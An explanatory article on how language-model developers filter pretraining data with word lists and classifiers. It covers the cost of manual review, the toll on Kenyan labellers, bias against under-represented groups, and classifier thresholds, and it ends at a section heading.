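# Filtering the training data of language models with word lists and classifiers: its aims, the cost of manual review, and the bias it introduces

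## What is training-data filtering, and what is it for?

Training-data filtering is the automatic deletion of text from a dataset before a developer trains a language model on it. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The simplest filter is a list of a few hundred banned words, while more elaborate filters are small models that give every web page a score. Developers use filters to remove abuse, pornography, private data, spam and badly made text. Filters also delete a good deal of harmless writing, and this affects some groups of people more than others.

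### How a model learns, and where the text comes from

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then compares this prediction with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make that token more probable. After enough sentences about France, "Paris" becomes the likely continuation of "the capital of France is". Any grammar, facts or rules of politeness the model learns at this stage come only from regularities in the text. Later stages train it to answer questions and decline some requests, but they build on what the model learned in pretraining.

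The full body of training text is called the corpus, and it has to be very large. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) puts the training sets of recent openly released models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, about 420 terabytes before compression.

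Developers often train on text that other groups have already processed. Held's team, which trains the open model Marin, started from 152 public datasets, and most of the data came from a few organisations that had already processed public crawls. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on a model small enough to run on a personal device, keeps the quality filters that the makers of its source datasets had applied. One group's decision to delete something can therefore affect models that other groups build years later.

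### The order of the steps

A program first strips the menus and code from each page. Filtering then usually goes by language, duplicates, quality and harm.

To filter by language, developers run a program that scores how likely a page is to be in, say, English, and drop pages that score below a set minimum. *MobileLLM-R2* uses a minimum of 0.65 out of 1. Deduplication removes repeated text, such as a press release or licence that can appear on thousands of pages. Exact copies are easy to find, and programs find near copies by comparing overlapping runs of words. In the *MobileLLM-R2* pool, deduplication removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly where datasets derived from Common Crawl overlapped. Quality filtering begins with fixed rules that remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. Many developers add a classifier, a small model that scores how closely a page resembles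 text they regard as good. Harm filtering uses word lists, classifiers for abusive language, blocklists of web addresses, and programs that mask personal data.

The order of the filtering steps is customary rather than fixed. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes quality filtering first, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers check language, apply rules, mask personal data and run a quality classifier in a single pass, then remove duplicates at the end. The order depends partly on computation, since running a step that needs little of it first leaves less text for a more demanding one. Developers also differ in how far they trust classifiers. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), its team cleaned the great majority of a 2.8-trillion-token corpus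 with rules and used classifiers only for cases that rules could not handle, to avoid "model-induced bias", a slant that comes from the classifier itself.

### What the filters are for

Developers filter for several reasons, and a filter that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

People usually think of filtering as a way to make a model insult, threaten or demean people less often, and toxicity classifiers and lists of slurs serve this aim. Wang and colleagues use "toxicity" to mean language so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive someone out of a discussion. Pretraining trains a model to continue text the way its corpus does, so a model trained on text with less contempt for particular groups should produce less of it.

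Sexual and private material calls for other tools: lists of sexual vocabulary, blocklists of pornographic sites, and programs that find and mask personal details. Personal details such as phone numbers are not offensive, but a model can memorise them and later reveal them to strangers. Deduplication helps because models memorise repeated passages more readily. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which it considerably lowered the success of attacks that exploit memorisation.

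Language checks, deduplication and quality filters exist mainly to get a better model from the same amount of computing. A token of casino spam takes as much computing to process as a token of an encyclopaedia. The AI company Reflection measured the gain from a better filter in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers ranked English web pages with their own quality classifier instead of a widely used public one, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The change had an average compute efficiency of 1.35 across models of several sizes, meaning that the old classifier would have needed 35% more computing to reach the same prediction error.

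A more recent aim is to prevent a model from learning information its developer doesn't want it to have, such as how to make a weapon. Filters for this purpose have to detect the subject of a page, regardless of its tone. Some work, such as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filters individual tokens.

In practice, the same filter often has more than one aim. *From Data to Device* (2026), the paper on ELMOD, a German model for mobile phones, describes deleting texts in which the share of profane words exceeds a limit, in the hope of both reducing problematic content and improving training quality. Such a filter could raise test scores but leave in most of the hostile text, or remove most of that text without raising scores. A single overall score for the finished model would not show which of these had happened.

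### What developers do, and what they disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, examined which filters developers use against harmful content. They collected technical reports on English-language models from six public leaderboards, followed their references, and searched for words such as "filter", "toxic", "bias" and "stereotype". They identified eight filtering strategies in the resulting 55 reports.

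| Strategy | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Takes text only from sources with an established reputation | BERT, an early Google model: Wikipedia and a collection of books, with no further filter |
| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a signal from elsewhere | OpenWebText: pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes |
| Quality-based | Deletes pages too unlike a set of reference texts | GPT-3, from OpenAI: a classifier compares pages with Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books |
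| Toxicity classifier | Deletes text that a small model scores as abusive | Dolma, the corpus of the open OLMo models: a classifier for hate speech |
| Rule-based | Applies a word list or another fixed rule | C4, a corpus from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot: a list of banned words |
| URL blacklist | Deletes everything from listed websites | RefinedWeb, the corpus of the Falcon models |
| Human-in-the-loop | Brings people into the selection | ROOTS, the corpus of the BLOOM model: language researchers drew up a list of sites to crawl |
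| Safety policy | Relies on the team's own assessment under its own policy | Gemini, from Google: the developers state that they remove harmful content under their policies |

Not all of these are strictly filters. Using all of Wikipedia is a way of choosing text, and Stranisci and Hardmeier include it because it was the standard approach before researchers began studying harmful training data. A "safety policy" relies on the team's own assessment of what is harmful, and it need not lead to deletion. They report that Meta detected toxic text when developing Llama 3 but did not remove it, and used the information at a later step. They group another ten models separately, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, because the reports on these models mention no strategy. Their developers may well have filtered heavily without reporting it, which a survey of documents cannot detect.

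Stranisci and Hardmeier also conclude from this reading that developers now disclose less than they did. Early models such as BERT had no harm filter to describe. A period of relative openness followed, when C4, for instance, was released in both filtered and unfiltered versions that anyone could compare. (They credit this openness to a 2021 critique of large language models by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, which cannot be right for C4 because the corpus is older than the critique.) Recent reports keep the standard documentation templates and fill them with generalities. In its few lines on Gemma, Google states that it used "both heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". It names no classifier or word list and gives no quantities. Stranisci and Hardmeier inferred the trend from their reading rather than from a count by year, but all ten models without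 any description date from 2023 or 2024, which is consistent with it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes Reflection's 501-billion-parameter model, shows where practice stood in late 2026. It has tables for the steps described here and compares rival classifiers, but it gives almost no detail on some other filters. The engineers began with 245 billion raw web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. They then sorted the pages into mathematics, code, science and technology, other English text, and other languages, because the usual quality rules would have deleted 80 to 88% of the tokens in the technical pages that Reflection eventually kept. For general English text, removing near-duplicates cut 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion, fixed rules cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion, less than 7% of the starting total.

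Reflection devotes one paragraph to harm. It states that it filtered out sexual content and scrubbed sensitive personal information across all pretraining data, and that it will add detection tailored to individual harms in future. The paragraph doesn't give the number of deleted pages, a threshold or an error rate. An appendix shows that the engineers still used older tools, since their measurements for each page included a count of words from a blocked list and a category from a blocklist of web addresses. An outsider can work out fairly well how Reflection judged quality, but can learn very little about whose pages it removed as unsafe.

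Developers have no technical need to keep their training data secret. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a model family together with its training data, the code that processed the data, and the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which they drew the final mixture. Anyone with enough storage can search that pool for a given page.

### Two things called bias

Supporters and critics of filtering both cite bias, but they mean different things by it. Supporters mean hostile or stereotyped content about a group, such as slurs, contempt, or the assumption that a nurse is a woman and a criminal an immigrant. A model trained on such content may repeat the insults. Critics mean that a group's dialect, concerns or ordinary life hardly occur in the corpus, so a model trained on it may have little to say about the group or may misunderstand what its members write.

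Researchers classify under-representation in different ways. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) treats stereotyping, denigration and under-representation as separate forms of "representational harm", a category that goes back to the scholar Kate Crawford. Stranisci and Hardmeier use "representational" for negative portrayals and count under-representation among "allocative" harms, a term that *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) reserves for the unfair distribution of things like loans and jobs. The 2022 paper also uses the term "capability fairness", which fits under-representation better. It means that a model should perform equally well for different groups unless there is a good reason for the difference.

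A filter that removes hostile text about a group can also remove much of the harmless text about it. In an invented corpus of one million pages, 1,000 pages mention a minority, and 200 of those are hostile. A word list that includes the minority's name along with slurs deletes 180 of the hostile pages and 400 of the 800 harmless ones. Among the remaining pages that mention the group, the hostile share falls from 20% to just under 5%, but the group's share of the whole corpus also falls, from 0.1% to about 0.04%. A developer who measures only hostility would see an improvement and miss the loss of harmless pages.

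Real filters do not always remove toxic text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran two word lists and two toxicity classifiers over Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. All four passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning. Yet when two linguistics students judged a sample of 500 sentences, they would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged, including a remark about a drag queen in a film who recalls the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the percentage does not apply to flagged text in general. In a test of seven filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) found that word lists and toxicity classifiers remove mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men.

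Filters unrelated to harm can also leave material out of the training data. In *Jais 3* (2026), the developers of an Arabic model report that rules against boilerplate can remove classical prose written with vowel marks, and that deduplication can collapse parallel sentences in different dialects, which are collected precisely because they are similar. They now adjust the filters for each source and accept the settings only after inspecting samples of the removed and retained text. Such checks seem to be uncommon. Among the 55 reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier single out one notable attempt to address under-representation, in which Dolma's developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

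## Why is the text not reviewed by hand?

People like the two linguistics students who rechecked flagged sentences would probably filter much of the web better than a word list, but there is far too much text for them to read. Manual review is also slow, and reading abusive text harms reviewers. Developers therefore ask people to judge words, examples and websites, and use programs to apply those judgements to billions of pages.

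### How long the reading would take

A rough estimate of the time manual review would take needs three assumptions: a token is about 0.75 English words, an adult reads about 250 words a minute, and a full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. The resulting estimate is too low, because it includes the time to read the text but not the time to decide what to remove.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, reports that the English text used to make C4 contained 1.4 trillion tokens in 1.1 billion documents. That is 1.05 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 70 million hours to read them, or 35,000 years of full-time work.

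C4 is small by current standards. DCLM-Pool, a public collection that researchers use to compare filters, holds 240 trillion tokens. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes it as all of Common Crawl before 2023. Reading DCLM-Pool once would take 12 billion hours, or 6 million person-years.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported for TIME magazine that OpenAI agreed to pay the outsourcing firm Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling abusive text. The most junior workers, in Kenya, took home about $1.32 an hour. The table uses both rates to estimate the cost of manually reviewing C4's source text, DCLM-Pool, and the 25.25 trillion tokens that Held and the Marin team gathered for their latest large training run.

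| Text | Tokens | Hours | Person-years | Cost at $1.32 an hour | Cost at $12.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text of C4 | 1.4 trillion | 70 million | 35,000 | $92 million | $875 million |
| Marin's datasets | 25.25 trillion | 1.26 billion | 630,000 | $1.7 billion | $15.8 billion |
| DCLM-Pool | 240 trillion | 12 billion | 6 million | $15.8 billion | $150 billion |

These figures are for one reader per page. A second reader would double them, bringing the cost of reviewing C4's source text to $1.75 billion at the higher rate. If the two readers disagreed about one page in ten, a third would have to settle 110 million pages, which would take another 7 million hours. By comparison, running the scripts that recreate the corpus costs thousands of dollars, according to the C4 audit.

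The pace at Sama provides a check on the assumed reading speed. Three workers told Perrigo that they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. At the workers' pace, 1.1 billion documents would take 40 to 66 million hours, and at Sama's pace 141 million. The comparison is loose, because the passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000 and the average document behind C4 has about 950. Still, the estimate of 70 million hours seems roughly right.

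It would be much more realistic for people to read only what a filter has flagged. C4's word list removed about 30 million documents, containing 42 billion tokens, that had passed every other filter. Reading those would take 2.1 million hours, or roughly 1,050 person-years, and cost about $26 million at the higher rate. A large company might be able to afford this, but a university could not. The review would restore harmless pages that the list had removed, but it would not catch abusive pages that the list had missed. If the list flagged the same share of a pool the size of DCLM's, there would be about 170 times as much text to read.

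Manual review would also be slow, and money would only partly solve that. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of 2.2 billion pages that took only two weeks, from 6 to 19 November. If those pages are as long as the ones behind C4, about 840,000 full-time readers would need a month to read them. About 768 million of the addresses were new to Common Crawl, and reading only those pages would still occupy more than 290,000 people for a month. Readers would also have to go back to many pages whenever the developer changed its standard, for example by deciding to keep medical pages about sex. With an automatic filter, the developer can edit a rule and rerun the program.

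### What the work does to the readers

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. At $12.50 an hour, that would buy 16,000 hours of work, enough to read about one in every 4,400 pages of C4's source text. But OpenAI wanted labelled examples of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to train a classifier to recognise similar text, rather than a corpus cleaned by hand. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the work contributed both to a detection tool later built into ChatGPT and to efforts to remove toxic text from training data.

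About three dozen people did the labelling, in three teams, one for each subject. Perrigo interviewed four of them and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. All four described lasting mental harm. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse, and told Perrigo that "by the time it gets to Friday, you are disturbed". They were entitled to counselling, but all four said the sessions were unhelpful and rare because of pressure to work faster. Sama disputed parts of this, saying that individual therapy was available at any time and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had left pay and mental health provision to Sama.

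Four interviews are too few to show how common the harm was among the three dozen workers, and people who had suffered may have been more willing to talk. Still, it would be surprising if reading such material for nine hours a day did no damage. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It attributed the decision to a separate pilot project in which, it said, OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted child sexual abuse material. Employees told Perrigo that managers had also blamed an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

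The end of the contracts brought the workers some relief but also reduced their income. Most moved to other projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families". In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave language work and content moderation to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. About 200 people in Nairobi were to lose their jobs when its Facebook contract lapsed. The four employees in Perrigo's report spoke anonymously, but TIME has also profiled one Sama worker by name, Richard Mathenge, who spent months with dozens of colleagues classifying hate speech and descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

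Automation places this burden on fewer people but makes it heavier for each of them. A few dozen people did the labelling instead of tens of thousands. However, a person labelling examples for a toxicity classifier reads abuse all day, while someone reading the web at random would mostly see shops, news and hobby forums. Reviewing only flagged pages, the cheapest form of manual review, would have the same drawback.

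Even careful readers don't always know how to label a text. In March 2022 a Sama worker had to label an explicit story that begins with a clearly forced sexual act and later describes the victim as reciprocating. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no answer. A written rule might have settled the case, but only if someone had anticipated it. Two studies described in later sections, the 2026 audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues and a 2021 study from DeepMind, measured how often readers agree about such labels.

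### Where people still decide

Someone has to write the word list. According to the C4 audit, the one used for C4 was first made to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. It may have been quite sensible there, since a user who isn't shown a word only has to type the remaining letters. When the same list is used to filter a corpus, one occurrence of a listed word removes the whole page. C4's developers judged 30 million documents with a list meant for deciding which words a search engine should suggest.

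Rules unrelated to offence can remove even more text. One standard rule for English text keeps a page only if it contains at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". When Mohri and colleagues applied only this rule to a random sample of DCLM-Pool, it left 50.4% of the tokens. Much of the discarded text was presumably in other languages, which the rule is largely meant to remove.

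With a classifier, people exercise judgement by labelling examples. OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label. If the number was 50,000 and the resulting classifier were run over the source text of C4, there would be one label for about every 22,000 documents. A reader who wrongly rejects a page loses only that page, but if the labellers regularly mistake a dialect for abuse, the classifier can learn the mistake and repeat it wherever the dialect occurs. Large numbers of independent readers would also make plenty of errors, but unless they shared a prejudice, many of those errors would fall on unrelated pages. A classifier's errors are more likely to fall on the same kind of page, though this consistency also lets a developer who finds an error correct it everywhere at once.

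Developers also decide how to combine classifiers that other people have trained. The report on *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, describes scoring 7.75 billion web documents with three existing quality classifiers. The developers sorted each score into one of 20 levels and gave every document the highest of its three levels, so a page that one classifier rated highly kept that rating even if the other two rated it lower. Taking the lowest level would have been just as easy to program but much stricter. The developers chose a rule for all of these documents without reading them.

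Choosing the sources, as language researchers did when they listed websites for the ROOTS corpus, is the oldest of these roles. Judging a whole website at once takes much less reading than judging each page, but it would still be too slow for the whole web. The November 2026 crawl covers 34.2 million registered domains, and spending five minutes on each would take about 1,400 person-years. A hand-made list is practical because its contributors look only for sites to include. They can add a newspaper or forum in a language that an automatic filter handles badly. But the list leaves out good sites that none of them has heard of, so the result depends on who was asked to contribute.

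Some developers choose whole datasets by a rule instead. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes replacing earlier reviews of sources with a single condition: the dataset had to be available under an open licence on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. How the publisher had obtained the text did not matter. Held's team also admits datasets by licence, and it reads them from the publishers' own copies, so text that a publisher later deletes also disappears from Marin's data. One of those datasets, a collection of computer code, is regularly updated to remove the work of programmers who ask for this. These programmers have a say in whether their work is used, which people do not have when a filter keeps or deletes their pages.

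People also check samples, which takes the least work of any form of human review and can reveal faults that no filter was designed to catch. Building the Tamil corpus took more of the project's time than training the model did. By reading samples, the developers found that one admitted source had placeholders in place of numbers and English words, and they dropped it. Such checks are often done late and by outsiders. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on a corpus of pre-1918 Polish, reports that people who audit published corpora keep finding things the builders did not report. Its own content audit took place before the text was prepared for training.

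A sample does not need to be large, because its accuracy barely depends on the size of the corpus. To estimate a filter's error rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs to read about 1,070 randomly chosen pages, which takes 68 hours at the reading speed assumed above. The C4 auditors read 50 documents by hand to check whether removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive, which leaves a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way.

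A random sample provides little information about small groups. If a minority appears on one page in a thousand, a sample of 1,070 pages will contain only about one such page, so the developer has to draw a separate sample for each group from the pages that mention it. Twenty such samples would take about 1,360 hours to read, less than one person-year, and cost $17,000 at Sama's contract rate. A second reader would double the cost, and the worst pages would still be unpleasant to read. Developers can't read a whole corpus, so they have good reason to filter it automatically, but they have little excuse for not knowing whom the filter affects.

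Automation applies a fairly small number of human judgements to many pages. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes curating training data as judging "which text is worth learning from". People make those judgements when they write a list, label an example or pick a website, usually after seeing at most a tiny fraction of the pages affected.

### Can language models do the reading?

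Language models can now read far faster and more cheaply than people. At $12.50 an hour and 250 words a minute, a human reader costs about $625 per million tokens. If a small language model could read a million tokens for an assumed ten cents, reading DCLM-Pool would cost $24 million instead of $150 billion. Unlike a word list, the model could also consider what a page is about.

Liang (2026) puts this into practice in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*. The method starts with an ordinary-language specification of useful training data. A large language model follows it and either turns the raw code of a web page into clean text or discards the page. The model replaces both the program that strips out menus and the filters that come afterwards.

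From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as the standard DCLM procedure and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC, another large public corpus. Liang then trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the results and measured their bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Models trained on the new data scored up to 12.9% lower than models trained on either of the older corpora. Keeping more of the web was compatible with getting a better model, at least at these sizes, which suggests that the older filters had been discarding a good deal of useful text.

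Running a large model over everything would still take too much computing. Running a model on a token takes roughly a third as much computing as training it on that token. If the pool held 240 trillion tokens and the curator were as large as the model to be trained, running it over the pool would take more than four times as much computing as training on the roughly 17 trillion tokens that might be kept. Liang therefore trained three much smaller models to copy the large one's decisions. The first is a very fast text classifier, and the others have 26 million and 68 million parameters. This cascade matched the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. The larger test models did even better on the cascade's output, which lowered their best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1%. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the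 code and models needed to reproduce it.

The paper's abstract doesn't state how much computing the large curator or the cascade used. Those figures matter for judging the gain, because a developer could have used the same computing for training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* proposes a suitable test for new selection criteria of its own kind, which is to compare them with less computing-intensive methods at the same total amount of computing, including the computing used to discover the criteria.

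The abstract also reports no results by group of people, and the 94.6% agreement doesn't show how any one group's pages are treated. Across a billion pages, the small models and the large one would disagree on 54 million, which might be spread evenly over the web or concentrated in a few dialects and subjects. If a group's pages made up 0.1% of the total, the cascade could wrongly discard all of them and overall agreement would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Bits per byte can also hide a small group's results when it is averaged over large test collections. Agreement measures only how closely the small models copy the large one, so if the large model rejects a kind of writing, a perfect copy will reject it too.

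The specification is itself a human judgement, and it plays much the same role as a word list. *DataOrchestra* (2026) describes a related system and prints some of the instructions given to a large model. The model had to judge whether the lines marked for deletion have educational value for a language model, and was told that catalogue data, lists without prose, sign-offs and page titles have "near-zero pretraining value" even when they are original text. Someone chose that standard, and a different one might keep a community's event listings or the closing lines of personal letters for the way people write them. The developers also trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to imitate a much larger one, but the extra size did not help. The test model trained on the 4-billion version's output scored slightly below the one trained on the 0.6-billion version's.

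Having several models vote does not avoid the problem. In *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the developers had several strong models independently answer questions about Chinese characters and pronunciation, and then had people check a sample. They point out that agreement between models does not show that the reasoning is correct. Models trained on much the same web text may well make the same mistakes.

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) proposes going further by using models trained on filtered data to filter the corpus again, and repeating this until what remains is fit for people to audit. This might make human review practical. It could also compound early mistakes, since a model trained on little of a group's writing may classify the rest of it poorly. Auditors would not see the pages removed in earlier rounds.

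## How do word lists and classifiers decide what to remove?

A toxicity classifier scores a page or sentence and removes it if the score passes a fixed limit. A word list is much simpler, but it has the side effect of removing long texts far more often than short ones.

### Matching words against a list

C4's developers used Shutterstock's search-suggestion list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). Shutterstock, which sells stock images, calls the choice of words subjective and gives the question that guided it: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It invites anyone to add words, and the list has versions for more than two dozen languages. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), a study of language models' vocabularies, puts the list at 403 words.

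A program normally looks for whole words, because a search for the letters alone would find "sex" in "Essex". C4's rule that one match removes the whole page comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the corpus. The developers could have deleted only the matching line, as they did for lines containing the word "Javascript", which were usually warnings to switch it on.

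Word lists match words regardless of their meaning in context. *Fietje* (2024), a report on an open Dutch language model, prints the list its developers used. It includes "zak", an insult that more often means a bag or a pocket, and "pleuritis", which Dutch speakers use as a curse but doctors use for an inflammation around the lungs. It also includes "verdomme", a mild oath similar to "damn", so a single use can remove a whole novel. The developers knew the list was strict but accepted the losses because they were continuing to train an existing model on high-quality text. They plan to add other measures, such as automatic classification.

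The choice of list also determines which kind of harm the filter targets. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran Shutterstock's list and a refined version of HateBase, a collection of hate-speech terms, over web text that mentions named people. The most frequent matches from Shutterstock's list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", though some matches for "dick" were presumably the name Dick. Those from HateBase were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". "Married to" is hardly ever an insult and is bound to be common in text about people.

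### Why long texts disappear more often

Suppose that each token has the same small probability *p* of being a listed word, independently of the others. A page of *n* tokens then contains no listed word with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the filter removes it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of removal is 4% for a page of 400 tokens, 33% for 4,000 tokens and 50% for about 6,900 tokens.

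Some developers require more matches before removing a page. *WebCode2M* (2024) describes a dataset of web pages for training models to write page code. Its developers removed a page only if it had more than 20 matches. They reasoned that an ordinary page may contain a few listed words while a pornographic one contains many, and they set the limit after manually reviewing results on a first batch. The table compares this rule with C4's, again with *p* at 1 in 10,000.

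| Length in tokens | Expected matches | Chance of removal after one match | Chance of removal after more than 20 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.04 | 4% | practically 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | 33% | practically 0 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 98% | practically 0 |
| 200,000 | 20 | practically 100% | 44% |

The higher limit protects everything up to the length of a short book, but a very long text can still exceed it even if it is no cruder than a short one. A limit on the share of listed words, like the one for the German model ELMOD, avoids this.

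In real text, a page that contains one listed word is likely to contain several, so fewer pages are affected than the formula predicts for the same total number of matches. Even so, the counts for C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* show a strong effect of length. The word list removed roughly 30 million of the 395 million pages it checked. These were only 7.6% of the pages but held 21% of the tokens, averaging about 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the remaining pages. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of pages removed, since pornographic stories, for example, can be long. The assumed value of *p* is also about right, since a rate of 1.6 in 10,000 would produce the observed 7.6% for a page of average length.

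### How a toxicity classifier is trained

Many developers get labelled examples from public collections of online comments released by Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google. Jigsaw also runs Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining datasets, describes training a classifier on 320,000 Jigsaw comments to imitate Perspective.

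The labels already simplify the raters' judgments. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, used comments from the discussion platform Civil Comments, each with the fraction of raters who had found it toxic. They labeled a comment toxic if that fraction was at least 0.5, so a comment that 45% of raters found toxic got the same "non-toxic" label as one that no rater found toxic. They labeled about 8% of the comments toxic.

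The program then has to turn each comment into numbers, called features. In one version, Reichert and colleagues used a list of 198,234 numbers, one for each word in the collection. A word's number is higher if it occurs often in the comment and lower if it is common everywhere, so "the" counts for little. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total *z*, and converts this into a score between 0 and 1:

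score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training adjusts the weights until toxic comments tend to score high and the others low. "Idiot" gets a large positive weight because it occurs mostly in toxic comments. A word can also get a positive weight because of the other words it appears with. In the comments Reichert and colleagues used, 14.9% of those mentioning an identity, such as "Muslim" or "bisexual", were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest. A classifier whose only input was whether a comment mentioned an identity would learn a weight of about 0.88, which multiplies the odds of toxicity by 2.4. A classifier that also uses all the other words can shift much of that weight to the insults. Yet every model the researchers trained on the original comments was still two to three times as likely to flag a harmless comment that mentioned an identity as one that didn't.

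In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe two classifiers used on a large corpus. They trained both with fastText, a program that represents words as lists of numbers, averages them and computes a score from the average. The training examples were the Jigsaw comments, which carry labels such as "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". For the hate detector, they treated comments with no label or only the label "obscene" as harmless, and all others as hateful. For the second detector, they treated every comment labelled "obscene" as a positive example. This second model detects abusive comments that mention sexual or obscene subjects, rather than sexual content in general.

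More recent classifiers often learn from labels written by a language model. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) needed a filter for old books and newspapers, on which classifiers trained on web comments do badly. One such classifier they tried gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". They had people score 15 passages and used the scores to choose a large model, Llama 3.1, and refine its instructions. Llama then scored 2 million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for discrimination by race or origin, gender, religion and ability. The team trained a much smaller classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of the results. Liang's 2026 system also trains small models to copy a large one.

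### Choosing a threshold

A classifier estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, and the developer removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. The score doesn't measure how much harm a text does. A trivial insult can score 0.95 because nearly every rater would recognise it as an insult.

Soldaini and colleagues tested two thresholds for filtering abuse out of Dolma, removing every sentence that scored above the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9%. Test models with 1.2 billion parameters generally did better when trained on the more heavily filtered text. The developers still chose 0.4, because their other filters removed mostly different text, so adding the stricter setting would have left them short of their target of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, for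 example, would have changed little. At 0.0004, however, the filter removes many sentences that the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless.

Arnett and colleagues add up the five scores Celadon gives each passage. They treat a passage with a total of 7 or more as toxic and have a large model rewrite it. A passage with a total of 4 to 6, or with a single score of 3 and zeros elsewhere, gets a content warning. All other passages stay unchanged. They chose lenient limits because historical text is scarce and both Llama and Celadon can be oversensitive.

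Developers must also decide how much text to delete when a sentence exceeds the threshold. Dolma's filter deletes only that sentence. If one bad sentence removes the whole page, longer pages are again more likely to be removed. A classifier that wrongly flags one sentence in 1,000 would remove 2% of harmless pages with 20 sentences and 18% of those with 200. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of several large corpora, measured toxicity in C4 by counting a document as toxic if it had at least one toxic sentence. Its classifier found toxic language in 5.75% of documents, while a word list found it in 0.01%. The word list's low figure is unsurprising because C4 had already been filtered with a word list. The classifier's figure probably includes both abuse that the earlier filtering had missed and harmless pages with one misjudged sentence.

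Different classifiers also flag different text. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three of them on the same text, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's fastText hate classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. Different thresholds may explain part of this, since Perspective and profanity-check used a strict threshold of 0.8, but they can't easily explain why profanity-check and fastText flagged such different sentences when their totals were similar.

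### Why most removed pages can be harmless

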